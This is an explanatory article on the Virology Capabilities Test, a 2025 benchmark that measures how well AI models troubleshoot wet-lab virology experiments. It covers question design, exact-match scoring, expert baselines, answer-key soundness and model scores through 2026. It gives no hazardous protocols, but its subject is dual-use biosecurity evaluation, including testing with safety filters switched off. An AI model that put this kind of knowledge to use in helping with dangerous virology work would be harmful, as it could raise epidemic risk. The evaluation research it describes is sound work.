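# The Virology Capabilities Test: how the 2025 benchmark was built

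## Why the authors tested practical laboratory knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which appeared in April 2025, is a benchmark of 322 questions that measures how well an AI model can help virologists work out why an experiment has failed. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that people use to compare AI models. The VCT is multimodal, meaning that it combines text with images, because virologists often have a problem to show as well as describe. It covers work in the wet lab, where people handle biological material, as opposed to computer work.

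Researchers at four institutions made the test, according to Chow's TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*: SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention; the Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit; the MIT Media Lab; and the Brazilian university UFABC. The lead author, Jasper Götting, earned a doctorate in virology at Hannover Medical School, according to a Foresight Institute profile, and joined SecureBio in spring 2024 to co-lead the project. The senior author, Seth Donoughe, is an evolutionary and cell biologist who led SecureBio's AI group until 2026. Several other authors also came from SecureBio. Dan Hendrycks, Nathaniel Li and Long Phan came from the Center for AI Safety, and Lennart Justen from the MIT Media Lab. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, supported the work, according to Donoughe and Mueller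 in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. This account is based on the authors' public descriptions of the test and later reports about it.

Virology is dual-use because the methods used in research on vaccines and antivirals could also help someone who wants to cause harm. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, Götting says this is why a robust measure of how much help a model can offer is needed. Donoughe told Chow that researchers had known for some time that AIs were fairly strong on academic-style information. Nobody knew whether AIs could also give detailed practical help, including with images and with the knowledge that experienced colleagues pass on in person.

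### Know-how that fits on paper

Those things are a large part of what biologists and sociologists call tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on through practice and conversation but seldom write down. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic biology and biosecurity*, quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". They also use the sociologist Harry Collins's classification. Weak tacit knowledge is what someone could put into words but hasn't, because they are unable or unwilling to, or because it isn't practical. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, which a newcomer acquires only by doing the task. Collective tacit knowledge develops among experts from different disciplines who work together, and is more than the sum of what each knows.

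Pipetting is a good example of the somatic kind. Jefferson and colleagues describe an amateur biology group in Manchester that compared its home-made equipment with commercial machines. The hardest part was loading the samples into a gel with a micropipette, a hand tool for moving tiny volumes of liquid. The more experienced members said the technique had taken them weeks to learn.

Although a written test can't measure manual skill, it can measure whether someone reads an ambiguous result correctly and picks a sensible next step, because an examiner can mark those answers right or wrong. Including images somewhat widens the range of knowledge it can test. An experienced virologist may recognize a failing cell culture at a glance and easily state the diagnosis, even without being able to explain how they recognized it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* lists visual knowledge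 alongside fundamental and tacit knowledge among the things the VCT covers.

The difference between knowledge that can be put into words and physical skill matters in arguments about AI and biology. In its *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report on one of its models, OpenAI concluded that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the work requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace. That claim is about somatic knowledge, so the VCT, which concerns what a novice could learn by asking a knowledgeable colleague, has no direct bearing on it.

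### Why biosecurity scholars cared about unwritten knowledge

For much of the 2000s and 2010s, worries about biological weapons centered on access. DNA synthesis was getting cheaper and the genomes of dangerous organisms were online, so many policy experts inferred that amateurs would soon be able to do what only professionals could do before. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, objected that such assessments marginalized tacit knowledge and so distorted the picture of the threat. Jefferson and colleagues made a similar case that year, drawing partly on iGEM, an annual competition in which undergraduates engineer biological systems. The students had a registry of standard parts, written protocols and considerable guidance from senior faculty, but they still went through many cycles of failed experiments.

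In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs, recounts a Soviet case in which a research institute sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant still needed five years to reproduce the weapon, and the gaps in its staff's knowledge closed only after scientists from the institute came to work beside them. The case is strong evidence that documents are not enough, but weaker evidence about which kind of tacit knowledge was missing, since the scientists could both demonstrate the work and talk it through with the staff.

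Scholars on the other side of the debate largely agreed that the barrier was real. Jefferson and colleagues quote two political scientists, Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, who in 2009 described synthetic biology as an "assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge" and counted that necessity among the most important barriers to producing biological weapons. The two sides disagreed about whether technology was weakening the barrier. Revill and Jefferson themselves accepted that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. A chatbot that answers like an experienced colleague would erode the barrier much further, at least for knowledge that can be put into words.

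Donoughe told Chow that lack of access to the right level of expertise was one of the major reasons past attempts to make bioweapons failed. Bryce Cai, a researcher at SecureBio, said in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025) that AI could raise the risk of deliberate or accidental harm by making rare expertise commonplace. AI companies also wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology, and SecureBio's AI program began in response to that demand.

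Not everyone accepts that a troubleshooting test measures the barrier the historians described. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticizes analysts who define tacit knowledge narrowly, as a stock of laboratory tips that better tools can turn into text. In her view, a user without training cannot tell good AI advice from bad, and even flawless instructions do not provide skill or the ability to adjust to local conditions. Donoughe has come to nearly the opposite view, that expert tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. He writes that SecureBio's studies so far have found scientists overestimating how hard it is to make their knowledge explicit.

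Donoughe and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree about how much of a scientist's expertise is irreducibly tacit, and neither settles the question. Donoughe reports no figures alongside the claim, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main cases are state programs that predate language models by decades. The VCT cannot settle it either, because its authors could include only knowledge that virologists had managed to write down. It can measure how much of that kind of knowledge a model already has.

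### What earlier tests left out

AI companies already had biology benchmarks when the VCT appeared. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) surveyed, for the research group Epoch AI, how eight companies tested for biological risk. The public benchmarks they found most often were the VCT, parts of WMDP, and parts of LAB-Bench. They judged the VCT substantially more informative about real-world risk than the other two, but they doubted that a high score on any such benchmark shows that a model could help an amateur.

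Four of the VCT's authors (Li, Phan, Justen and Hendrycks) had worked on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark from March 2024. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, at a cost of over $200,000. They wanted to publish the questions openly without giving attackers anything useful, so they wrote about precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous knowledge and removed sensitive material. They also intended the benchmark to be used for "unlearning", in which developers remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model and check that its score falls.

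Ho and Berg thought that the resulting items often resembled science quiz questions, possibly because the designers had optimized for unlearning rather than for laboratory practice. Li and colleagues had acknowledged that although a model with a low score on their test probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps. This limitation mattered by April 2025 because models were scoring high. OpenAI's o1 scored around 87 percent on WMDP, against 60 percent for human experts, according to Hendrycks and the writer Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). Hendrycks and Hiscott granted that a test of theory left doubt about practical ability, and presented the VCT as the complement that addressed it.

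LAB-Bench, which the research organization FutureHouse released in 2024, came closer to testing practical laboratory work. One part of it, ProtocolQA, tests troubleshooting. The question writers took a protocol (the written instructions for an experiment), introduced an error, and asked the model to find or fix it. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe the newer version in *LABBench2*, a successor that keeps this approach. An expert changes a detail, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would unambiguously fail, then describes the failure and asks for the single error that would produce it. Laurent and colleagues also acknowledge that the original LAB-Bench used multiple-choice answers to make grading easier, and that models have since come close to the maximum score on several of its parts.

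Planted errors can be hard to find. When OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions as short-answer items and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates, the median scientist scored 42 percent. On BioLP-bench, another test with a critical mistake inserted into each protocol, experts averaged 38.4 percent. The main criticism of ProtocolQA is therefore its lack of realism. Ho and Berg doubted that artificial errors reflect the ones that occur in real laboratories, and they pointed out that anyone attempting the work could look up the correct public protocol. Comparing the two texts would reveal a planted error, but it would not explain why an experiment fails when the protocol is correct. Such failures can happen because water, equipment and reagents differ from one laboratory to the next.

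They also objected to LAB-Bench's scope. It covers biology in general and draws on published information, and its makers did not set out to measure risky capabilities. The VCT explicitly targets tacit knowledge that matters for work with animal viruses.

OpenAI had already built a test that came closer to measuring practical laboratory knowledge. It worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security settings, to write two types of multiple-choice question. An outsider could answer the tacit-knowledge questions only by tracking down the people who wrote the relevant papers or by knowing people in the field. Only people who had tried the protocol themselves knew the answers to the troubleshooting questions. In December 2024, every model OpenAI tested beat the median expert's score of 57 percent, but none beat the experts' consensus score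 of 80 percent.

A second set had 50 open-ended questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had met in their own careers. The VCT also draws on working scientists' experience. OpenAI gave this set less weight, treating it as context, because the questions were open-ended and the graders had only an ideal answer to compare responses with.

Outsiders could not examine OpenAI's questions. As OpenAI noted in its April 2025 report on the o3 and o4-mini models, an unpublished set cannot leak into a model's training data. But readers have to take the quality of the questions on trust, and other companies' models go untested, a complaint Ho and Berg made about company evaluations generally. Several companies had SecureBio's questions even before the VCT came out. OpenAI's December 2024 report includes results on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, which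 look like an earlier version of the same test, and Google DeepMind has reported results under the VCT's former name, VMQA. OpenAI's later *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* report includes TroubleshootingBench, which uses real-world errors in expert-written protocols that rely on tacit knowledge.

Ho and Berg's preference for the VCT deserves some weight, though it isn't fully independent, since they thank Götting, Donoughe and Justen for feedback on the article. They also had reason to find the VCT useful in mid-2025 because models still had room to improve on it, with a best score of 43.8 percent. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0 percent for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

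### Asking a colleague

The authors modeled the VCT on a common laboratory conversation. In SecureBio's account, Götting recalls that during his doctorate, he and his fellow researchers often took a wet-lab problem to several colleagues in turn. These colleagues, some of them still doctoral students, had each spent two to twenty years on variations of a particular technique. The person with the problem would show pictures of cells or gels, share sections of a lab notebook, and say which next steps they were considering. Nobody asked the head of the laboratory a question they could have answered with two minutes on Google.

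Götting writes that the VCT simulates the experience of asking for help with a failed experiment. In a typical question, as Donoughe describes it, a researcher explains what they have been growing, under which conditions and for how long, says what they know about the failure, and asks for the most likely cause. This scenario explains much of the design, including the images, the focus on diagnosis, and the requirement that questions be "Google-proof", meaning that a non-expert with web search cannot answer them.

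A laboratory needs several advisers because each one knows a narrow area. A language model might do well because its training text covers the whole field. Götting suggests that it has in effect pieced together conversations with hundreds of specialists from fragments in papers, online forums and patents. If that is right, some of the knowledge scientists call tacit was at least partly written down, but scattered too widely for any one person to collect. That would make it weak tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, the sort that information technology can erode.

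Cai calls the VCT "pretty limited" because it measures only single-turn exchanges, in which the model receives a scenario and answers once. The test therefore doesn't fully imitate asking a colleague for help, since a colleague would probably ask a question or come and look at the plate.

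## How the questions were written, reviewed and filtered

The Virology Capabilities Test was meant to cover knowledge held by working virologists, so its team first had to recruit some. According to SecureBio's account, they sent emails and went to the 43rd annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Götting found it hard to fit enough context into a cold email, although many people joined that way. Talking to dozens of virologists at the meeting drew a lot of interest. Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged almost six.

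The one-year minimum for contributors is low. The Center for AI Safety describes the people who wrote and checked the questions as PhD-level virologists, which fits the average contributor better than the minimum. The low minimum isn't obviously a flaw, since some of the colleagues Götting used to consult were still doctoral students.

Götting writes that 68 experts contributed over 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, or about seven each. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers, instead mention 57 expert virologists, and neither they nor Götting explain the difference. Hendrycks and Hiscott also write that many questions came from niche but practical problems in the contributors' own experiments. The questions therefore depend on what the contributors happened to have worked on and remembered, and probably aren't a representative sample of what goes wrong in virology laboratories.

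### Three criteria

Every question was meant to be important and validated as well as Google-proof. SecureBio defines an important question as one that tests knowledge essential for competent laboratory work, and a validated question as one whose answer other experts have verified.

The benchmark relies mainly on its choice of writers and reviewers to make sure the questions are important. Götting says the test covers the problems on which virologists think a person is most likely to fail without experienced guidance. Of the three criteria, importance is checked least directly. An experienced virologist can say that a problem matters, but this doesn't measure how often the problem stops an experiment, and Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves describe some of the problems as niche.

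The questions were validated through double-blind peer review, in which reviewers and question writers do not know each other's identities. This makes it easier for a junior scientist to object to a senior one's answer. The reviewers also edited the questions. According to Götting, each scenario ended up representing a few virologists' consensus on the right way to solve a problem, and the answer key records that consensus.

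Consensus is weaker evidence than an experiment, because reviewers can judge whether a diagnosis looks right but can't establish from a written scenario that the suggested change would have fixed the experiment. During the evaluations, SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. Either the models or the key could be wrong, and the score doesn't show which. If the key is wrong, a model loses credit for a correct answer.

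To make the test Google-proof, its developers had non-experts try the questions with web search and removed the ones they could answer. The pictures probably helped too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes them as original micrographs and photographs, which are less likely to appear online with an explanatory caption.

A later experiment gives some idea of how well this filter worked. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave VCT questions to people they classed as biology novices, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology. Those who could use the internet but no language models had up to an hour and a half per question and scored 5.1 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for experts. This is good evidence that ordinary non-experts can't answer most of the questions by searching the internet. But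 only ten people took part in this part of the study, four of the researchers had also worked on the VCT, and a biology graduate with the same internet access might do better.

The meaning of "Google-proof" also depends on what counts as a web search. Zhang and colleagues had to tell the participants without language models to avoid Google's AI Overview, which puts an AI-written answer above the search results. The VCT's questions are hard for a non-expert using a conventional search engine, but someone who searches Google today may get a language model's help without asking for it.

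After review, editing and non-expert testing, 322 questions remained, fewer than two-thirds of those submitted. Götting doesn't say how many were removed at each step. Of the remaining questions, 221 contain an image and 101 are text-only. A model that can't process images can take only the text-only part, so its score isn't directly comparable with another model's score on the full set.

### What the authors left out

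The VCT covers virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. SecureBio lists virus isolation, genetic manipulation, tissue culture and experimental troubleshooting among the test's topics. The test excludes general methods of molecular and cell biology, and a small portion of virology material that the authors judged too hazardous.

The first exclusion removes much of the everyday work in a virology laboratory. Virologists rely on general techniques for handling DNA, proteins and cells, and a newcomer could fail at one of these before reaching any problem the VCT covers. A high score therefore gives little direct evidence of whether a model could help with these techniques. SecureBio has a separate benchmark for them, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which it modeled on the VCT.

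Because of the second exclusion, the test measures knowledge close to the most dangerous material but not knowledge of that material. Götting stresses that every technique in the VCT is a standard method used daily in beneficial research, and that the test does not measure hazardousness as such. Anyone who uses a VCT score to judge what a model knows about more dangerous work is assuming that the skill carries over.

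Results from similar tests make that assumption more plausible. SecureBio also modeled its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test on the VCT. It covers practical work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially concerning for misuse. In SecureBio's April 2026 assessment, the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that scored 52.0 percent on the VCT scored 56.2 percent on the molecular biology test and 64.7 percent on the pathogen test. Experts also found those two tests easier, averaging 32.5 and 31.0 percent according to Zhang and colleagues, so the model's higher scores don't show greater skill. Still, there is no sign that its knowledge was limited to what the VCT covers. Scores on the other tests don't change the fact that the VCT leaves out material its creators judged too hazardous to include.

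### How an answer earns credit

Some questions are about what to do next rather than what caused the failure. Cai describes the task as deciding which factors in the scenario are relevant and which to change.

The questions work in two formats. In the open-ended format, the model writes its own answer. This is closer to the conversation between colleagues that inspired the test, since a researcher with a failed experiment doesn't usually have a list of possible explanations that is certain to include a right one. SecureBio grades its open-answer tests against a rubric. The rubric for one of them, World-Class Biology, lists points that an answer must contain and points that it must not.

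In the other format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the correct ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott call this multiple-choice, but SecureBio's term, multiple-response, is more exact. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts whose scores serve as the human baseline answered in this format, so people and models faced the same task.

The clearest statement of the scoring rule comes from a company that uses the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents an AI model whose weights anyone can download, gives a formula that amounts to this:

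$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of questions where } M_q = K_q}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of questions, $K_q$ is the set of statements the answer key marks correct for question $q$, and $M_q$ is the set the model selects. A model gets credit for a question only if the two sets match exactly, with no partial credit if it misses a correct statement or adds an incorrect one. Reflection AI applied this rule to the later version of the test, VCT-v2, but the rule is consistent with SecureBio's description of the multiple-response format, in which a model must select all the correct answers.

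This rule has a large effect on the numbers. Take an invented example in which every question has five statements, and a test-taker judges each one independently with 75 percent accuracy. The chance of judging all five correctly is 0.75 multiplied by itself five times, or about 24 percent. With 85 percent accuracy on each statement, the chance is about 44 percent. An improvement of ten points in judging statements thus becomes an improvement of twenty points in the score. The effect also depends on the length of the list:

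| Accuracy on each statement | Fully right, 4 statements | Fully right, 5 statements | Fully right, 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flips) | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 32% | 24% | 6% |
| 85% | 52% | 44% | 20% |

The statements in a real question are not independent, because they all concern one scenario. A test-taker who finds the cause may get them all right, and misreading the picture may lead to several errors at once. When errors cluster, a test-taker gets more questions fully right than the table suggests for the same accuracy on single statements. The table is therefore only a rough guide to how the scoring works, and it can't be used to convert a published score into accuracy on single statements. It does show that the experts could average about 22 percent and still be right about most of the statements they read.

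The novices, who scored 5.1 percent, may have done little better than guessing. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would score between 0.1 and 6 percent, depending on the length of the lists. On an ordinary test with four options and one right answer, guessing would earn 25 percent.

Exact matching doesn't distinguish near misses from other wrong answers, so Zhang and colleagues also computed an edit distance, the number of statements one would have to add or remove to make an answer correct. Suppose three statements are correct, and one participant selects two of them and nothing else, while another selects nothing. Exact matching gives both a score of zero, but the first has an edit distance of one and the second has an edit distance of three.

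Evaluators also have to decide how to score a model's refusals, which can happen with questions about viruses. Reflection AI counts a refusal on the VCT as a wrong answer. SecureBio often publishes "refusal-corrected" scores, which leave out refused questions. If a model refused 20 of 100 questions and answered 48 of the other 80 correctly, it would score 48 percent by the first method and 60 percent by the second. Both methods give the same score for the GPT-5.5 version above, because SecureBio observed no refusals from it on the VCT.

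Reflection AI used software that has models answer in a template containing a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the software then treated clear selections as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before marking to avoid underestimating those models.

### Clues in the answer options

A list of statements can contain clues about which ones are true, even for a test-taker who hasn't understood the problem. A writer may make the true statements longer or more carefully qualified than the false ones, or include two that contradict each other, so at least one must be false. A model that used these clues could score well without knowing much virology.

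*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards built by filtering a model's training data, found this problem in the biology questions of the earlier benchmark WMDP. For a more robust version, the researchers discarded questions that three other language models had guessed correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without ever showing it the full list of options.

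WMDP's questions have four options and one right answer, so this finding doesn't directly apply to the VCT. Exact matching makes lucky guesses much rarer, and a clue that exposes one false statement isn't enough to earn credit. But exact matching can also magnify the effect of clues that run through the whole test. In the invented example, clues that raised a model's accuracy on each statement from 75 to 85 percent would add twenty points to its score, even though it knew no more virology.

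The novices saw the same lists of statements, had plenty of time, and still scored 5.1 percent, which is some evidence that the clues are not obvious. However, a language model might notice subtler patterns than a person would.

SecureBio has since revised the test. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the new version, VCT-v2, as more resistant to shortcuts. Reflection AI gives the release date of VCT-v2 as July 24, 2026 and its size as 279 questions, of which 172 require images and 107 are text-only. The total fell by 43, but the number of text-only questions rose by six, so besides removing questions, SecureBio must have added some text-only ones or reworked some that used to need an image.

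SecureBio ran both versions on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released in November 2026, with OpenAI's system-level biological filters switched off. It reports a refusal-corrected score of about 61 percent on each version. If the model had relied heavily on the shortcuts that the revision closed, its score should have dropped, other things being equal. This is moderately good evidence that those shortcuts contributed little to the model's score on the original test.

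However, the two versions contain different mixes of questions, and if the new mix was easier for the model, that could have hidden a drop in its score from closing the shortcuts. The result also doesn't rule out clues that survived the revision, since these would raise both scores alike. And it covers only one very capable model from late 2026. The models tested on the original version in 2025 were weaker in virology, and the scores of some may have depended more on the wording of the options.

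The method from *Deep Ignorance* would test for remaining clues more directly. An evaluator could show a model the statements without the scenario or the picture and see how often it still selected the right set. If the statements contained no clues, the model should do about as well as random guessing. A higher score wouldn't prove that there were clues, since an expert might also recognize some statements as true or false in any laboratory. Asking the questions in the open-ended format would remove the options, but it would require a rubric and a grader whose judgments someone would have to check.

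## How virologists set the human baseline

SecureBio had expert virologists take the Virology Capabilities Test. Their results are the human baseline for judging whether a model's score is high or low.

### Questions matched to each specialist

Each virologist declared their areas of expertise and received a subset of questions from those areas. According to AI Frontiers, they had not helped to write or review any of these questions, so they couldn't remember the agreed answers. Zhang and colleagues report that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource, including the internet, except language models and colleagues.

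According to Götting's account for SecureBio, the questions were tailored to each virologist to see how they perform on methods they count among their top competencies. Because virologists specialize, this sets a higher bar for models than giving every expert every question. Suppose a hypothetical virologist gets 25 percent of questions right inside their specialty and 8 percent outside it, and the specialty covers a tenth of the test. They would score just under 10 percent on the whole test. A model that scored 15 percent in every subject would beat them overall, even though it does worse in their specialty. On a subset tailored to that specialty, the model would have to beat 25 percent.

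Other conditions put the humans at a disadvantage. The virologists could not consult colleagues, although the test imitates that kind of help, and half an hour is short for a problem that a researcher might normally think about for days. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had at least three times as long. The virologists also declared their own specialties, and anyone who listed a method they had used only briefly would pull the average down. The baseline is best read as the score of a specialist who works alone and fairly quickly.

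### From matched questions to a percentile

Because the experts answered different sets of questions, evaluators compare a model with one expert at a time. Suppose an expert gets 4 of 20 matched questions right. The evaluators take the model's answers to the same 20 questions and find that 9 are right, so the model beats this expert. They repeat the comparison for every expert, each time on that expert's own subset. If there are 40 experts and the model beats 30 of them, it has outperformed 75 percent of the experts and is at the 75th percentile. In symbols:

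$$\text{percentile} = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of experts with } m_i > e_i}{E}$$

Here $e_i$ is the score of expert $i$ on their own subset, $m_i$ is the model's score on the same subset, and $E$ is the number of experts.

A model's accuracy on the whole test is the share of all 322 questions it gets right, which is different from its percentile among the experts. A model can be at a very high percentile and still get most of the test wrong if the experts do even worse. The percentile also ignores the size of each win, so beating an expert by 5 questions to 4 counts as much as beating them by 15 to 4. The advantage of the percentile is that it compares the model and each expert on identical questions. Comparing a model's accuracy on the whole test with the experts' average on their subsets is rougher, since the subsets may be harder or easier than the whole test.

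Small subsets make the individual comparisons noisy. An expert who gets such questions right 22 percent of the time would average 4.4 out of 20, but about one time in ten, luck alone would put the score below 2 or above 7. In an extreme case, the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every expert but one on World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge, and that expert had answered only two questions. This noise tends to lower the percentile of a model that really is better than all the experts, because a few of them will get lucky.

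### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The experts averaged 22.1 percent on their tailored subsets. When the VCT came out in April 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and outperformed 94 percent of the experts (95 percent according to AI Frontiers) on matched questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 percent, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6 percent.

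Models had already been ahead of the typical expert for more than a year. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median virologist, and AI Frontiers puts it at the 67th percentile. OpenAI's GPT-4o was at the 53rd, which fits Cai's description of it as matching the median virologist in their narrow area. Götting points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived only in the fall of 2024, so they can't explain how models first got ahead. Reasoning models later extended the lead, with OpenAI's o1 at the 89th percentile.

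SecureBio has kept testing new models since then. It now posts its results on a public dashboard and runs its evaluations under identical configurations so that scores are comparable across models. The table combines the 2025 results with two from 2026.

| Model | Accuracy on the whole VCT | Experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
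| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release, April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (pre-release, mid-2026) | about 54% | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model in SecureBio's testing to outperform every expert, and GPT-5.5 was the second. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol did too. A model that outperforms every expert is already at the top percentile, so any further improvement would show in its accuracy instead.

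As of December 2026, SecureBio puts GPT-6.2 Astra's score at about 61 percent, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra's. Claude Opus 5.5 is also at the top of SecureBio's chart. These scores are corrected for refusals, so they reflect what the models know rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

The same chart gives the expert baseline as 21.6 percent instead of 22.1. The change may be because SecureBio's report refers to median baselines, whereas the 2025 figure was an average. The half-point difference hardly matters compared with a gap of almost 40 points.

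A model can outscore the experts and still have room to improve on the test. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models described the VCT as saturated because a model had exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since even o3 was far from a perfect score. A model that scores 61 percent still misses nearly four questions in ten, and how much it can improve depends on how many of those questions have a correct answer key.

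### Is the answer key sound?

Specialists with internet access answered only 22 percent of the questions in their own field correctly, so the answer key may be wrong. The scoring partly explains the low average, because it gives no credit for a nearly correct selection. But the result surprised even the researchers who built the test.

Götting bases his explanation on the fact that the answer key records a consensus among experts. Individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than the team expected, while the leading models were surprisingly good at it. He infers that the models' training text represents expert consensus well, so a model's answer works like "the wisdom of the crowd", in which individual errors tend to cancel out.

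The models' scores give this reading some support. The models took no part in the review, and guessing seldom earns credit, so when GPT-6.2 Astra reproduces about 61 percent of the answer keys, those keys must reflect more than the private opinions of a few reviewers. They could still be wrong, since if mistaken advice is common in the literature, reviewers and models may both have absorbed it.

The same score limits how many answers in the key could be wrong. If a model seldom matches a wrong answer in the key, at most about 39 percent of the key's answers can be wrong. The true share is probably much lower, because the model must also miss some questions that are just difficult. Ho and Berg argued in 2025 that a 50 percent error rate would be implausibly high, given the extensive review and the error rates typical of benchmarks. They also thought the questions were specialized enough to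 reach the limits of expert consensus, which makes some errors likely.

Wrong answer keys would not by themselves explain why models beat experts. If one key in ten were wrong and nobody ever matched a wrong key, the experts' score on the remaining questions would rise from 22.1 to 24.6 percent, and o3's from 43.8 to 48.7 percent. o3 would still get about twice as many right. Wrong keys would favor the models only if models matched them more often than experts did, for instance because the models and the keys repeated the same errors from the literature.

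The authors do not claim that the answer key is perfect. Götting writes that models consistently disagreed with a few of the answers, which made the team think about how to measure progress where "expert knowledge stops being a reliable yardstick".

### Telling a hard question from a faulty one

A low success rate can't distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong answer key. If three specialists answer a sound question and each has a 22 percent chance of getting it right, the chance that all three miss it is 0.78³, or about 47 percent. No expert would agree with the key on almost half of such questions. Tailored subsets make this worse because fewer experts see each question.

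The specific wrong answers are more informative. A list of five statements allows 32 selections. If a question is hard because people lack the knowledge, their wrong answers should be spread across many of these. If several specialists independently choose the same "wrong" selection, the answer key should be rechecked. Agreement among models is weaker evidence, since they are trained on overlapping text and may share a misconception. The disagreements SecureBio noticed are therefore a good reason to recheck those questions, but they don't show that the models were right.

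It would also help to check which experts get each question right. Experts who do well on the rest of their subset should usually do better on a sound question than those who do badly. If the strongest experts keep missing a question that weaker ones get right, the answer key may be wrong, although detecting this reliably would take many more answers per question.

For a doubtful question, SecureBio could recruit new specialists, have them answer without seeing the answer key, and then show them the reasoning behind it. If they had overlooked something, most should accept the explanation. If they still object, the key may be wrong, or the right answer may depend on how a particular laboratory works. Where the specialists remain divided, someone would have to run the experiment. Only this last check doesn't rely on expert opinion, but it is much too slow and expensive to use on all 322 questions.

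### Teams of virologists

If the answer key records a consensus, virologists working as a group should match it more closely than they would alone. One may notice a detail in the picture that another missed, and a third may have seen the same failure before. A team baseline also allows help from colleagues, which the individual baseline ruled out.

The comparison with teams came out of a forecasting study. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how various AI capabilities would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, and raised this to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the VCT. They report in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* that this result led them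 to measure how teams perform on the test.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the summary published by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that models had already crossed the threshold. As of April 2025, o3 matched the best of five teams of virologists, which most of the forecasters had not expected until after 2030. The summary describes the work as a collaboration with SecureBio.

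Comparing a model with a team is a more demanding test than comparing it with individuals. A model may outperform a lone specialist partly because its knowledge is broader, and a team can narrow that gap by pooling its members' knowledge. The result makes it harder to attribute o3's advantage to the rule against asking colleagues.

Five teams are a small sample, however, and the best of fifty would probably have scored higher. The result is also not independent of the people who made the test, since Donoughe is an author of both. The model tested dates from early 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on the VCT is about 17 points higher than o3's. Cai said in 2025 that SecureBio had ideas for evaluations that go beyond human expert performance, but that these would require new tools.

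## What a score shows about laboratory ability

By 2026 the leading models were outscoring every virologist who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. A high score does not by itself show whether a model would help someone in a laboratory. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that an AI safety evaluation is an experiment, and that a valid result may not support the broader claim people want to base on it.

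A VCT score measures how often a model's single answer to a written problem matches the answer key. That skill helps in practice only if someone can describe their own problem well enough for the model to diagnose it, can notice when the model is wrong, and can carry out the advice by hand. The advice also has to address whatever was holding the work back.

### What the authors concluded

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott called performance on the VCT "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability", because the questions are practical and specific. They also argued that public models raise biological risk by orders of magnitude, since skills once confined to a few hundred top virologists could reach hundreds of millions of people. They assume that access to a model gives a person those skills, which is the point in dispute. They granted that no freely available model could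 create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

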